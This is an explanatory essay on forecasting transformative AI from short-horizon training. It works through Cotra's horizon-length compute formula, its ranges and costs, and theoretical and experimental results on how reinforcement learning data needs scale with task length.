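# Timelines to transformative AI from training on short tasks with quick feedback

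## What the forecast claims and what its terms mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend partly on how developers train AI models, especially on how long a model has to work before it gets any feedback. A programmer who repairs a failing software test can rerun it and know within seconds whether the repair worked, while the head of a company who picks a new product may not know for years whether the choice was right.

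AI models learn mostly from short tasks with quick feedback. In *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, guessed that about 90% of training consisted of predicting the next word and another 9% of simple coding problems and short essays. Such tasks are easy to grade, and a data centre can run them a billion times a day, whereas nobody can found a company or lead a political campaign that often. Some forecasters still think this kind of training will lead to transformative AI within years. Their critics reply that the work that matters takes months, and that learning to do it requires far more computation and a different kind of training.

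### How training produces a signal

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, developers run existing text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows in the text. The program works out how much each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) contributed to the error, then changes them all slightly to make the right token more likely. No person has to grade the predictions, and every token yields a correction. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates would take a human about 3,000 years to read.

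Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model attempts a task, such as changing a program, and a scorer gives the result a number called the reward. The scorer can be a set of software tests, a human rater, or a second model that predicts the rater's verdict. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. An attempt may contain thousands of choices but receive only one score, so training discourages a sound decision in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that caused the failure. Researchers call the problem of distinguishing good choices from bad ones within an attempt credit assignment.

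Developers combine the two methods. Cotra sketched how they might automate customer service calls. They would pretrain a model on text from the internet, train it further to predict what human agents said in recorded calls, then use RL on quality ratings from customers or supervisors. Calls last a few minutes, so even a rating given at the end comes quickly. She thought the model could learn most of what it needs from even quicker feedback, since much of the job is writing sensible English. Short-horizon training is training in which each attempt gets its score within seconds or minutes of the model's own working time. It includes pretraining as well as RL on quick tests.

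Both methods use computation, or compute, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in a training run measures its size. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the research group Epoch AI. The count is useful to forecasters because they can put a price on it, which is much harder to do with ideas or data.

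### What counts as transformative

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 and soon found that most readers underestimated how large a change it meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser contrasted the term with "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes from the Black Death or either world war.

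Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, quantified this by defining AI as transformative if it makes economic growth about ten times faster. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. That is annual growth of roughly 32% instead of 3%.

A model can do a lot of useful work and still fall well short of that bar. In 2020, Cotra thought it likely that short-horizon models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable labour. Her list included telemarketing, scheduling, copy-editing, routine programming and repetitive factory work, all of which divide naturally into short, similar pieces. She thought tenfold growth would require a single model to do something harder. It would have to either replace workers across a wide range of jobs, learning each new job about as fast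 as a person does, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering, and so speed up some other technology that transforms the economy. Karnofsky's definition in *Forecasting transformative AI* is based on research alone and requires AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

Two qualifications make this standard somewhat easier to meet. Cotra told Filan that a set of specialised models might have a transformative effect together before any single model could. The AI Futures Project watches for an earlier milestone, AI that programs as well as the best humans, because its forecasters expect such systems to speed up AI research and so bring about the remaining capabilities. On that view, a narrow skill with quick feedback could be enough to start the process, even if the first systems with that skill still can't run a company.

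### The forecast as four premises

The case for short timelines from short-horizon training needs all of the following.

1. Training on tasks with quick feedback improves models predictably as developers spend more compute on it.
2. The resulting skill carries over to tasks much longer than those in training.
3. Developers can afford the necessary compute within years.
4. Skill of this kind is enough for transformative effects.

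Predictable scaling has the most support. Epoch AI cites the regular returns to larger training runs as one reason to treat compute as the main bottleneck in AI progress. But these returns are in performance on the training task, and usefulness can lag behind. Cotra observed that GPT-3 had seen many times more text on almost any topic than any person had, yet in 2020 it was still much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job.

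The forecast depends most on carry-over, which could happen in at least two ways. First, long tasks may break up into short ones. Karnofsky's example is a model that gets a million tries at reading a half-finished essay and writing a good next sentence. Once it does this well, it can write a whole essay by repeating the step, without ever having been trained on whole essays. Second, the easiest way to do well on short problems may be a method that also works on long ones. Cotra expected a large enough model, trained on sums with more and more digits, to learn the actual rules of arithmetic, which work for numbers of any length. It is less obvious that managing a project resembles either case, since a good next step in a year of research is harder to recognise than a good next sentence.

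The cost of training transformative AI depends on whether skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones. If it does, developers pay only for short attempts, and the remaining questions are how chip prices will change, how much algorithms will improve and how much developers are willing to spend. If it doesn't, developers have to pay for many long attempts, and transformative AI may take decades instead of years.

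METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of the tasks that AI can do, warns against reading its results as evidence that such skill is enough. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have standards of success that no algorithm can score. This is a strong reason to doubt the automation of whole jobs, but a weaker reason to doubt the route through AI research, much of which consists of writing and running code.

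### The objection and its two parts

The first part of the objection is that a model learns from many tries, and each try at a longer task takes more compute. A million tries at a one-second task add up to less than twelve days of working time, compared with 114 years for a one-hour task. If long tasks need about as many tries as short ones, total compute grows in proportion to task length. Each try still ends in a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes the technologist Steve Newman's remark about month-long projects that "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

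The second part is that more of the same training would not produce the right ability at any affordable price. Cotra's version starts from the inefficiency of standard training. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years' worth of play to master the video game StarCraft, and OpenAI's Dota system needed 7,000 years' worth, while professional human players train for a few years. A researcher or a new employee constantly meets things that no training set contained, so Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that anyone would design such a learning procedure by hand. She thought developers would more likely have to train models on the task of learning itself, which is called meta-learning.

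Natural selection presumably shaped the human talent for learning over many generations, each months or years long. If training has to imitate this, it may take a comparable amount of a model's running time to tell which of two similar models learns better. Cotra offered this only as a naive default and gave several reasons why the true figure could be much lower.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a similar complaint about current practice in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies buy custom environments for training models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that there would be little point in training a system in these skills beforehand if one that learns like a human were close. MIT Technology Review drew a slightly different boundary in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue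 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). RL has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

Different evidence bears on the worries about cost and kind, so it helps to keep them separate. Cheaper chips or better use of each attempt would resolve the worry about cost but not the worry about kind. A model that learned an unfamiliar job in a week would largely resolve the worry about kind, however much its training had cost.

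### Where the dispute comes from

Cotra's report made the disagreement explicit by estimating how much work a model must do to get one useful piece of feedback. She measured this work in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the work a human does in a second, however fast the model runs. She found any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Depending on the value, her median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Karnofsky reported that reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

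The question became practical from late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and then o3 made large-scale RL central to the field and developers had to spend compute on long attempts. In spring 2026 Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* recalled that progress had been expected to slow for this reason, and offered a prize for the best explanation of why it apparently had not. The software engineer Sean Goedecke offered two conjectures in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* Companies may have got far more out of the same chips by fixing mistakes in their training code. Practice on longer attempts may also have mainly taught models not to give up, which might take little training.

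### Four quantities called "horizon"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "horizon". Writers use it in at least four senses, and a single task can have a long horizon in one sense and a short one in another.

A coding task might take a skilled engineer two working days, and a test program might check the result in one minute. A model that attempts the task by writing 500,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second would work for about 83 minutes, and the test would run once, at the end.

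| Quantity | What it measures | Value for this task |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | The length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI succeeds half the time | The task counts as 16 hours long; a model with a 16-hour horizon has roughly even odds on it |
| Trajectory length | The steps or tokens in one training attempt before it gets a score | 500,000 tokens |
| Feedback delay | The time in the world between an action and a usable signal of whether it was good | One minute for the last edit, nearly an hour and a half for the first |
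| Effective horizon length | How much model working time it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse | About 40 subjective hours if the final test is the only signal; possibly far less |

The METR time horizon describes what a trained model can do, while the other three terms describe how training or feedback works. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), defined the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and noted that AIs usually finish much faster than people do. The horizon does not measure how long an AI can work alone. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

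A task with a short trajectory can still have a long feedback delay if its result depends on events in the outside world. A model could recommend a job candidate in 1,000 tokens, and the employer might need a year to find out whether the advice was good. The attempt uses very little compute, and the computers can do other work during the wait. Faster chips shorten the delay in the coding task, where nearly all of the waiting is for the model itself, but they would not shorten the employer's wait.

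Effective horizon length is Cotra's term, and the hardest of the four to define precisely. The 40-hour figure comes from converting 500,000 tokens at a human reading speed of three or four tokens per second. The figure is based on the assumption that nothing before the final test gives any hint of quality. Developers could tell a better model from a worse one much sooner if they also gave credit for each part of the program that worked, but they would need more than one attempt to tell if luck decided many of the attempts. Cotra's example of a short effective horizon is OpenAI's Dota system. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system became a strong player with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

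The horizon length hypothesis is the claim that the compute needed to learn a task grows in proportion to the task's effective horizon length. The cost objection depends on whether this hypothesis is true, which METR's measurements alone cannot show. A model's METR time horizon can rise because developers trained it on longer attempts or because skill from short attempts carried over, and the two explanations imply very different amounts of compute.

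## How feedback delay enters an estimate of training compute

Cotra built the horizon length hypothesis into her forecast as a multiplication. Her formula for the compute it takes to train a transformative model is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the amount of arithmetic the model does in one subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. F × H is the compute needed for one data point, a stretch of work just long enough to give a useful signal. P is the number of parameters in the model, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. Total training compute is the product of these two quantities, so doubling the horizon doubles the total. Experiments on a toy image task in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) later supported a modified version of this rule, which adds a fixed amount of data to the part that grows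 with the horizon.

### Where the other values come from

The value of F is based on the human brain, whose computing power Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and the central estimate counts each firing as one to ten operations. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so processing inside neurons would change the total much only if each neuron did over a thousand times more arithmetic than each synapse. Cotra told Filan that people who reject this estimate mostly suspect the brain does a lot more computing somewhere that nobody has properly appreciated.

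She then set F at 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain. A transformative model would not have to do everything a person does, which might reduce F by a factor of ten. But she thought human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolved ones. Eyes, for example, are smaller than cameras, take less energy to make and have more megapixels.

To get from F to the number of parameters, Cotra looked at existing neural networks, which typically do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run through the network, which gives a language model one token). She expected 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She picked a ratio of about 30, towards the upper end, because researchers would try to limit the number of parameters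 to save on data. A model with an F of 10¹⁶ would then have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

K and α describe how much more data a model needs as it gets larger. Cotra drew on machine learning theory and on experiments, especially a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Her central value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points. She used 1,700 for K in a worked example.

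Cotra derived P from F, so a mistake about the brain's computing power changes both F and the data requirement. If F should be ten times higher, P also rises tenfold and the data requirement about sixfold, so the total goes up about 63 times. She told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important number to get right, because all her methods use it in some form, and that H came second. Within the formula, however, H was her largest source of uncertainty, at about nine orders of magnitude compared with a couple for the brain's computing power.

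### What counts as a data point

For a language model, a data point can be a word and the correction that follows it. For a system that plays StarCraft, it might be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. Cotra also gave Filan the example of a student who works on a math problem for an hour and then looks up the answer in the textbook. In evolution, one data point is an animal's life, and the signal is whether the animal reproduced.

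A long horizon is different from a noisy signal, although machine learning researchers often use the word "noise" for both. Suppose a program learns to label photographs, but a coin toss decides whether it finds out if each label was right. It would need more photographs, but it could process them all at the same time because no label depends on another. To make coffee, by contrast, someone has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait for it to boil and pour the coffee, in that order, before anyone can judge the result.

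Cotra separated horizon length from noise because she was estimating future compute needs from past training runs. Those runs already included some noise, and she had no particular reason to expect more of it. But horizons seemed to be getting longer. In 2015, developers training systems on Atari games used settings that gave little weight to rewards more than about seven seconds away. By 2020, the equivalent figure for complex strategy games was several minutes. She expected this trend to continue with harder and more realistic tasks, so a simple extrapolation from past runs would probably be too low.

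A long horizon can also make training slow, even if the developers can afford the compute. Cotra gave Filan the example of a run with 100 million data points. The run might process 100,000 of them at once, so it would need 1,000 sequential steps. If every data point lasted a subjective year, those steps would take a thousand years at human speed. A model that ran a thousand times faster could finish in one year with the same number of FLOP. Cotra expected very long horizons to require such speeds, with thousands of forward passes per second. People could not give feedback that fast, so human feedback could supply only a tiny part of the training data.

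### Three ranges and what they cost

Cotra divided the possible values of H into three ranges and gave each tenfold step within a range the same probability. Epoch AI lists the weight she put on each range.

| Range | Effective horizon length | Middle value | Cotra's median cost in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
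| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 20% |

All the times are subjective. One second is close to the shortest horizons in use in 2020, and 32 years is longer than it took an early human to grow up and have children. Her report gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, apparently by mistake. She described the three ranges as equally wide and the long one as having a middle value of one year, which is possible only if the long range starts at a million seconds, or about 12 days. Epoch AI's summary uses that figure.

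The remaining 35% of the weight covers other ways to estimate training compute, such as using the total computation in a human childhood or in the whole evolution of the brain. It also includes a 10% chance that all of these estimates are far too low.

The short range is a good test of the formula. Raising 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters to the power of 0.8 gives about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 650 trillion data points. At 32 subjective seconds per data point and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which is twenty times her median for the range.

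The discrepancy comes from the amount of data. Cotra calculated her medians using probability distributions for both K and α, rather than fixing K at 1,700. The median requirement was about 22 trillion data points, a thirtieth of the figure above. With that amount of data, the formula gives 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to her 10³¹.

Even so, her medians are not quite consistent with the formula. The middle value of H rises about a thousandfold from one range to the next and nothing else in the formula changes, so training compute should rise by the same factor. But the medians in her report are more than 3,000 times apart, while those Epoch AI gives (10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷) are only about 300 times apart. When Cotra shared the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that the report might contain errors. It is safest to assume that each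 median could be off by a factor of ten or more. The choice of range matters much more, since it changes the compute estimate by at least five orders of magnitude.

Later research also changed the data term. In 2022, DeepMind's study of a model called Chinchilla found that data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so α should be 1 instead of 0.8. The study recommended about 21 tokens per parameter for a model with a trillion parameters. If each token counts as a data point, the same ratio gives Cotra's model about 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about 300 times her central requirement, and raises the training compute for the short range to around 2 × 10³³ FLOP. This increase is still smaller than the effect of moving from the short range to the medium one.

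Training with a long horizon can be affordable if the model is small. Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does, with a horizon of one subjective hour. She thought the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with at least 3 billion parameters and an F of 10¹¹. Training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At the same price, training a transformative model in the short range would cost $100 trillion by her median estimate.

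### Tasks that mix short and long horizons

Most tasks involve skills with different horizons. StarCraft players use their reflexes constantly and make tactical decisions several times a game, but they find out only at the end whether their strategy worked. A language model can learn some grammar from almost any sentence, but it needs long stretches of a novel to learn to keep a character's description consistent. H therefore has to be an average over all the training data points.

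Cotra illustrated this with a simulated body that has to learn to walk and gets a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to control the limbs is complicated, but the feedback is quick. The choice of direction has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the body only has to learn to keep going left. Suppose learning to walk takes a million data points of one step each, and learning the direction takes 100 data points of 10,000 steps each. The average horizon is then only about two steps, even though the 100 long attempts use half the compute.

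Cotra had heard three views about where the average would end up for a transformative model. One was that short-horizon training would dominate, because pretraining would give the model most of the concepts it needs and a little extra training would then bring it to human level on a wide range of tasks. On this view, H stays near the bottom of the short range.

The opposite view was that a fixed share of the data points would have to be long, particularly to teach the model to learn complex new skills over months or years. If 1% of data points lasted a subjective year, the average would be at least 3.7 days, however short the others were. If 10% did, the average would be more than a month.

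The human genome gives some reason to think the long share could be small. It holds only about 750 megabytes, which limits how much evolution can have stored in it. Cotra separately estimated the training compute for a model with one parameter per byte of the genome and a horizon of about five years. Her median was 3 × 10³³ FLOP, less than in the medium range, because a model with so few parameters needs far fewer data points. But she was sceptical of this estimate because, by the same reasoning, a model that learned video games as quickly as people do would have cost only about $2.25 million to train, and nobody had managed to build one.

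An intermediate view was that training would use fewer data points at longer horizons, because skills learned on short tasks partly carry over to long ones. Cotra modelled this with ten horizons, each ten times as long as the last, from 1 second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). A share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, with the longest horizon taking whatever is left. If q is 0.5, half of the data points last one second, a quarter last ten seconds and an eighth last 100 seconds. Only one in 512 lasts 32 years, but these account for 23 of the 25 days in the average length of a data point.

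The table gives the result for three values of q. The costs use Cotra's F and her median of 22 trillion data points.

| q | Share of data points that last 32 years | Average horizon | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.8 | 0.00005% | 15 minutes | 2 × 10³² |

The average is this sensitive because each step up makes the attempts ten times longer and multiplies their number by 1 − q, so the compute used at each length changes by a factor of 10 × (1 − q) from one step to the next. If q is 0.5, each step uses five times as much compute as the one before, and the longest attempts account for most of the total. If q is 0.9, every step uses about the same amount, and the average falls to nine seconds.

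The compute estimate falls by five orders of magnitude as q rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and nobody had measured q. Even at q = 0.8, about one data point in two million lasts 32 years. With 22 trillion data points, that makes 11 million attempts of that length, which use more than half of the compute. A low average horizon therefore doesn't show that short-horizon training would work on its own. That would require skill from short tasks to carry over so well that the model needs hardly any long attempts.

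When Cotra began her investigation, she leaned towards thinking that long-horizon training would dominate. By the end she was very uncertain, and she thought different intuitions about this question were an important reason the people she had talked to disagreed about timelines.

### Work that suits short horizons

Cotra was more confident about which jobs short-horizon training could handle. The work had to divide into short pieces, and developers had to be able to either collect good examples of it or build a training environment for it. In customer service, the start-up Apprente, which McDonald's had bought, was already automating drive-through orders. Cotra also expected AI to book restaurants and doctor's appointments, look up papers and format citations.

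By 2020, the company TabNine had trained a code autocomplete tool on about two million files, and Microsoft had trained one on 1.2 billion lines of code. Cotra thought RL could improve such models further, and that the models could write some of the tests used to score them.

Conventional robots struggle with factory work such as tying knots, painting and gluing because the objects vary slightly each time. A neural network could learn to cope with this variation, partly in simulation, as OpenAI's robot did when it learned to handle a Rubik's cube.

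Cotra claimed only that developers could design suitable training for these jobs, not that it would be practical or worth the money in 2020. She also warned that automating a given share of today's work would probably reduce employment by much less, since new technology creates new work.

Some professional work falls in between, with natural horizons of hours or days. A venture capitalist studies one company after another and decides whether to invest in each. Lawyers, consultants and doctors also often have to understand a new problem quickly and give advice. As with advice on a job candidate, waiting years for the outcome adds little to the training compute. Cotra thought an AI could be very valuable for this part of the job even if it couldn't maintain the long professional relationships that investors also depend on.

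Many of these jobs may not need a model on the scale of the brain, in which case automating them would take far less training compute. In Cotra's formula, compute falls faster than model size, because a smaller model needs both less arithmetic per second and less data. A model a thousand times smaller than her transformative one would take about 250,000 times less compute to train. In the short range, that reduces her median to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 16 times what Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

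### How far training runs are from the estimate

For a full-sized transformative model, the gap is still large. Epoch AI reported in 2022 that training compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, or nearly sevenfold a year. If it had kept growing that fast from PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By this extrapolation from old data, those runs would be about 2,000 times smaller than Cotra's median for the short range and about six million times smaller than her median for the medium range.

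The real gap is smaller, because Cotra's medians assume the methods of 2020 and algorithms have improved since then. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. At that rate, the short-range median would fall to between 1 and 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2026, still several hundred times more than the extrapolated run. Progress may have been faster. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an analysis by a critic named Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, a measure that combines larger training runs with better algorithms.

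A forecaster who expects transformative AI from runs of roughly this size therefore needs another assumption besides a small H. Even with a horizon of one subjective second, the shortest Cotra considered, her central values give about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 40 times the extrapolated run. Better algorithms could close that gap, or a model much smaller than she assumed could be enough. If H is several hours, these two factors would have to close a gap of a factor of more than a million.

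## Whether longer tasks need proportionally more training data

Cotra's forecast depends on the horizon length hypothesis, the idea that longer tasks need proportionally more training data. In theory, the data needed could grow faster or more slowly than that. Most of the direct experiments use video games and toy tasks.

### Why one late reward makes learning noisy

The simplest RL method, the policy gradient, learns from complete attempts. For every action in an attempt, the training program works out which small change to the parameters would have made that action more likely. It adds up these changes and multiplies the sum by the reward. For an attempt with T actions, the update is:

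Update = R × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

R is the reward, and s₁ is the change that would have made the first action more likely. Averaged over many attempts, the update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The update from a single attempt is mostly noise, because R multiplies every term, including those for actions that didn't affect the result.

The noise grows with T. Making one action more likely makes the alternatives less likely, so each s term averages to zero over the actions the model might have taken. This is true whatever happened earlier in the attempt, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. A sum of 200 terms has about 200 times the variance of one. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the sum to a random walk, which tends to drift further from its starting point with every step.

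Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the variance of the update is at most C × T, where C is a limit on the average squared size of each s term. Averaging over a batch of B attempts divides the variance by B, so the batch may have to grow in proportion to T to keep the noise the same.

The proof gives only an upper limit, so Wei and colleagues also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, where the model has to swing a pendulum upright, and HalfCheetah, where it has to make a two-legged body run. Attempts lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions and earned a single reward at the end. They divided the variance of the update by the squared size of the average update, which gives roughly the number of attempts a batch needs before the signal is as strong as the noise. From the shortest attempts to the longest,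 which were 40 times as long, this number rose 41-fold in Pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold in HalfCheetah (from 144 to 4,032), close to the increase expected from the simple argument. Their runs with language models showed a broadly similar pattern, but the tasks differed in more than length.

If a task ten times as long needs ten times as many attempts, and each attempt takes ten times as many steps, total compute rises a hundredfold. In Cotra's formula it would rise only tenfold, because the number of data points stays the same. Her definition of the horizon, H, could include the extra factor, since H is the working time it takes to tell whether a change helped. But she based her ranges on how long tasks and lives last, without squaring those times.

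The difference is large for the tasks that developers now use. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that an answer to an easy mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and that software agents in one experiment averaged about 131,000 tokens per task. All else equal, the longer task would take 262 times as much compute to learn under Cotra's rule and about 69,000 times as much under the squared rule.

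*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes an even worse case, in which the variance of the final reward grows exponentially with the horizon because the same action can lead to many different endings. This growth must soon stop if the reward is 0 for failure and 1 for success, because the variance of such a reward is at most 1/4.

### Methods that weaken the link

The squared growth in training requirements comes from the learning method as well as the task. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) described two common ways to reduce the number of steps that matter. Discounting gives less weight to rewards that come long after an action. A value function, or critic, is a model that predicts the final reward from the situation partway through the task, so an action can get credit as soon as the prediction improves.

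Discounting can bias the update by giving too little weight to benefits that come late, and a critic can bias it when its estimates are wrong. In HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues compared critics with a method that scores each attempt against others from the same starting point. The critics' updates were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons, but their average update pointed further from the right direction in all 90. Larger batches reduce noise but can't correct this bias.

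Salimans and colleagues tested evolution strategies, a method that avoids this growth in noise. It makes a small random change to the model's parameters, runs a whole attempt, and then moves the parameters towards the changes that earned high rewards. The randomness comes from one change per attempt instead of T separate choices of action, so this source of variance doesn't depend on T. On most Atari games, the method matched the final performance of a standard RL algorithm but needed 3 to 10 times as much data as that algorithm.

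Evolution strategies fit Cotra's formula unusually well, because they directly test whether a change to the model helped, as in her definition of H. The number of attempts need not grow with T, but each attempt takes T steps, so the compute grows in proportion to T. However, the method has to find useful changes to the parameters by trial and error. In the worst case, the number of updates grows with the number of parameters, although Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters.

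### Proofs that long tasks need few extra attempts

Some theoretical results point to a much weaker dependence on task length. They concern small artificial worlds with a fixed number of situations, or states, and a fixed set of actions. The learner has to find out by trying what each action does in each state. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of attempts must grow in proportion to the task length T, even if the total reward for an attempt can't exceed 1.

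Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* The number of attempts their algorithm needs grows only with powers of the logarithm of T, the number of steps per attempt. Lengthening attempts from 100 steps to 10,000 only doubles the logarithm.

The proof first builds a finite list of strategies that contains a nearly optimal one for any world of the given size. The list gets longer as T grows, but the number of attempts needed to evaluate all its strategies depends on the logarithm of its length.

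The algorithm can evaluate so many strategies because it reuses its experience. It records what followed each action in each state, and combines these records to simulate how another strategy would have done. It makes a new attempt only when a simulation is likely to run out of records. A long attempt in an environment with few states keeps returning to the same ones, so it adds many useful records and gives the learner far more information than a single pass or fail.

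This algorithm takes exponential time to run, so it is useful mainly as a proof. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient one that also needs fewer attempts. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number it needs is:

Attempts = SA/ε² + S²A/ε

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and ε is how far the learner's average reward may fall short of the best possible. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives about 1.2 million attempts to reach an ε of 0.01. Even if every attempt is a single step, the problem needs about a million. An earlier guarantee by Zanette and Brunskill, for an efficient algorithm, is that it would need at most about 1.4 billion attempts if each lasted 1,000 steps.

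Researchers call these guarantees "horizon-free", but the name is misleading for a compute forecast because the guarantees limit the number of attempts, not the number of steps. Each attempt still takes T steps, so if the number of attempts barely changes, the total number of steps grows roughly in proportion to T, as in Cotra's formula. The proofs are therefore evidence against growth with the square of T, but they do not show that long tasks take as little compute to learn as short ones.

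They also depend on conditions that language models don't meet. The number of attempts needed grows with the number of states, and for a language model the state includes all the text so far. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible two-token texts. A model that works on a long project almost never returns to the same state, so it can't build a table of what each action does in each state.

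The rules of the world must also stay the same from the first step to the last. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the rules can differ at every step, the reward lost during learning unavoidably grows by an additional factor of √T. Learning then takes roughly T times as many attempts, so the total data needed again grows with the square of the task's length. Real projects probably fall between these two cases. The skills needed to plan a product differ from those needed to sell it, but both rely on reading, arithmetic and judging what other people want.

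Neural networks can transfer what they learn from one situation to similar ones, which a table can't do. The theory covers this only in simple cases. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies worlds that can be described linearly with a limited number of features, where the data requirement depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. But neural networks learn their features during training, and developers don't usually train them with the systematic exploration that these algorithms use. The proofs show that the number of attempts needed doesn't have to rise steeply with task length, but they can't be used to predict how steeply it will rise for language models.

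### An experiment with handwritten digits

Jacob Hilton and two colleagues at OpenAI isolated the effect of the horizon in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They built a toy task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step, the model saw a random digit, chose a label, and immediately got a reward of 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. Its labels didn't affect which digits came next.

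The researchers kept the task the same and varied h, which set how far ahead the training algorithm counted rewards. At h = 1, the algorithm credited each choice only with its own reward. At higher values, it also credited the choice with later rewards, giving less weight to more distant ones. At the highest value, 256, these included rewards for hundreds of later digits. The choice didn't affect those digits, so their rewards only added noise.

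They calculated that the variance of the update should be approximately:

Variance = Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise from the task itself, and Π sets the size of the noise from crediting the wrong choices. The bracket is zero when h is 1, about 8 when h is 10, and about 254 when h is 256. A proportionally larger batch can cancel out the extra variance, so the total number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

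To check this, the researchers counted how many samples models of different sizes needed to label 99% of the digits correctly. Each sample was one digit, so they were counting steps, which makes the result comparable with Cotra's compute estimate. The results closely followed the predicted pattern. The fit was worse for larger models and short horizons, and at the very shortest horizons the number of samples fell as h rose. The researchers suspected that poorly tuned training settings were the cause.

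The fixed part makes a big difference to what the rule implies. Suppose the fixed part is a million samples and each unit of h adds 10,000.

| h | Samples needed | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 million | |
| 100 | 2 million | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 9.2 times |

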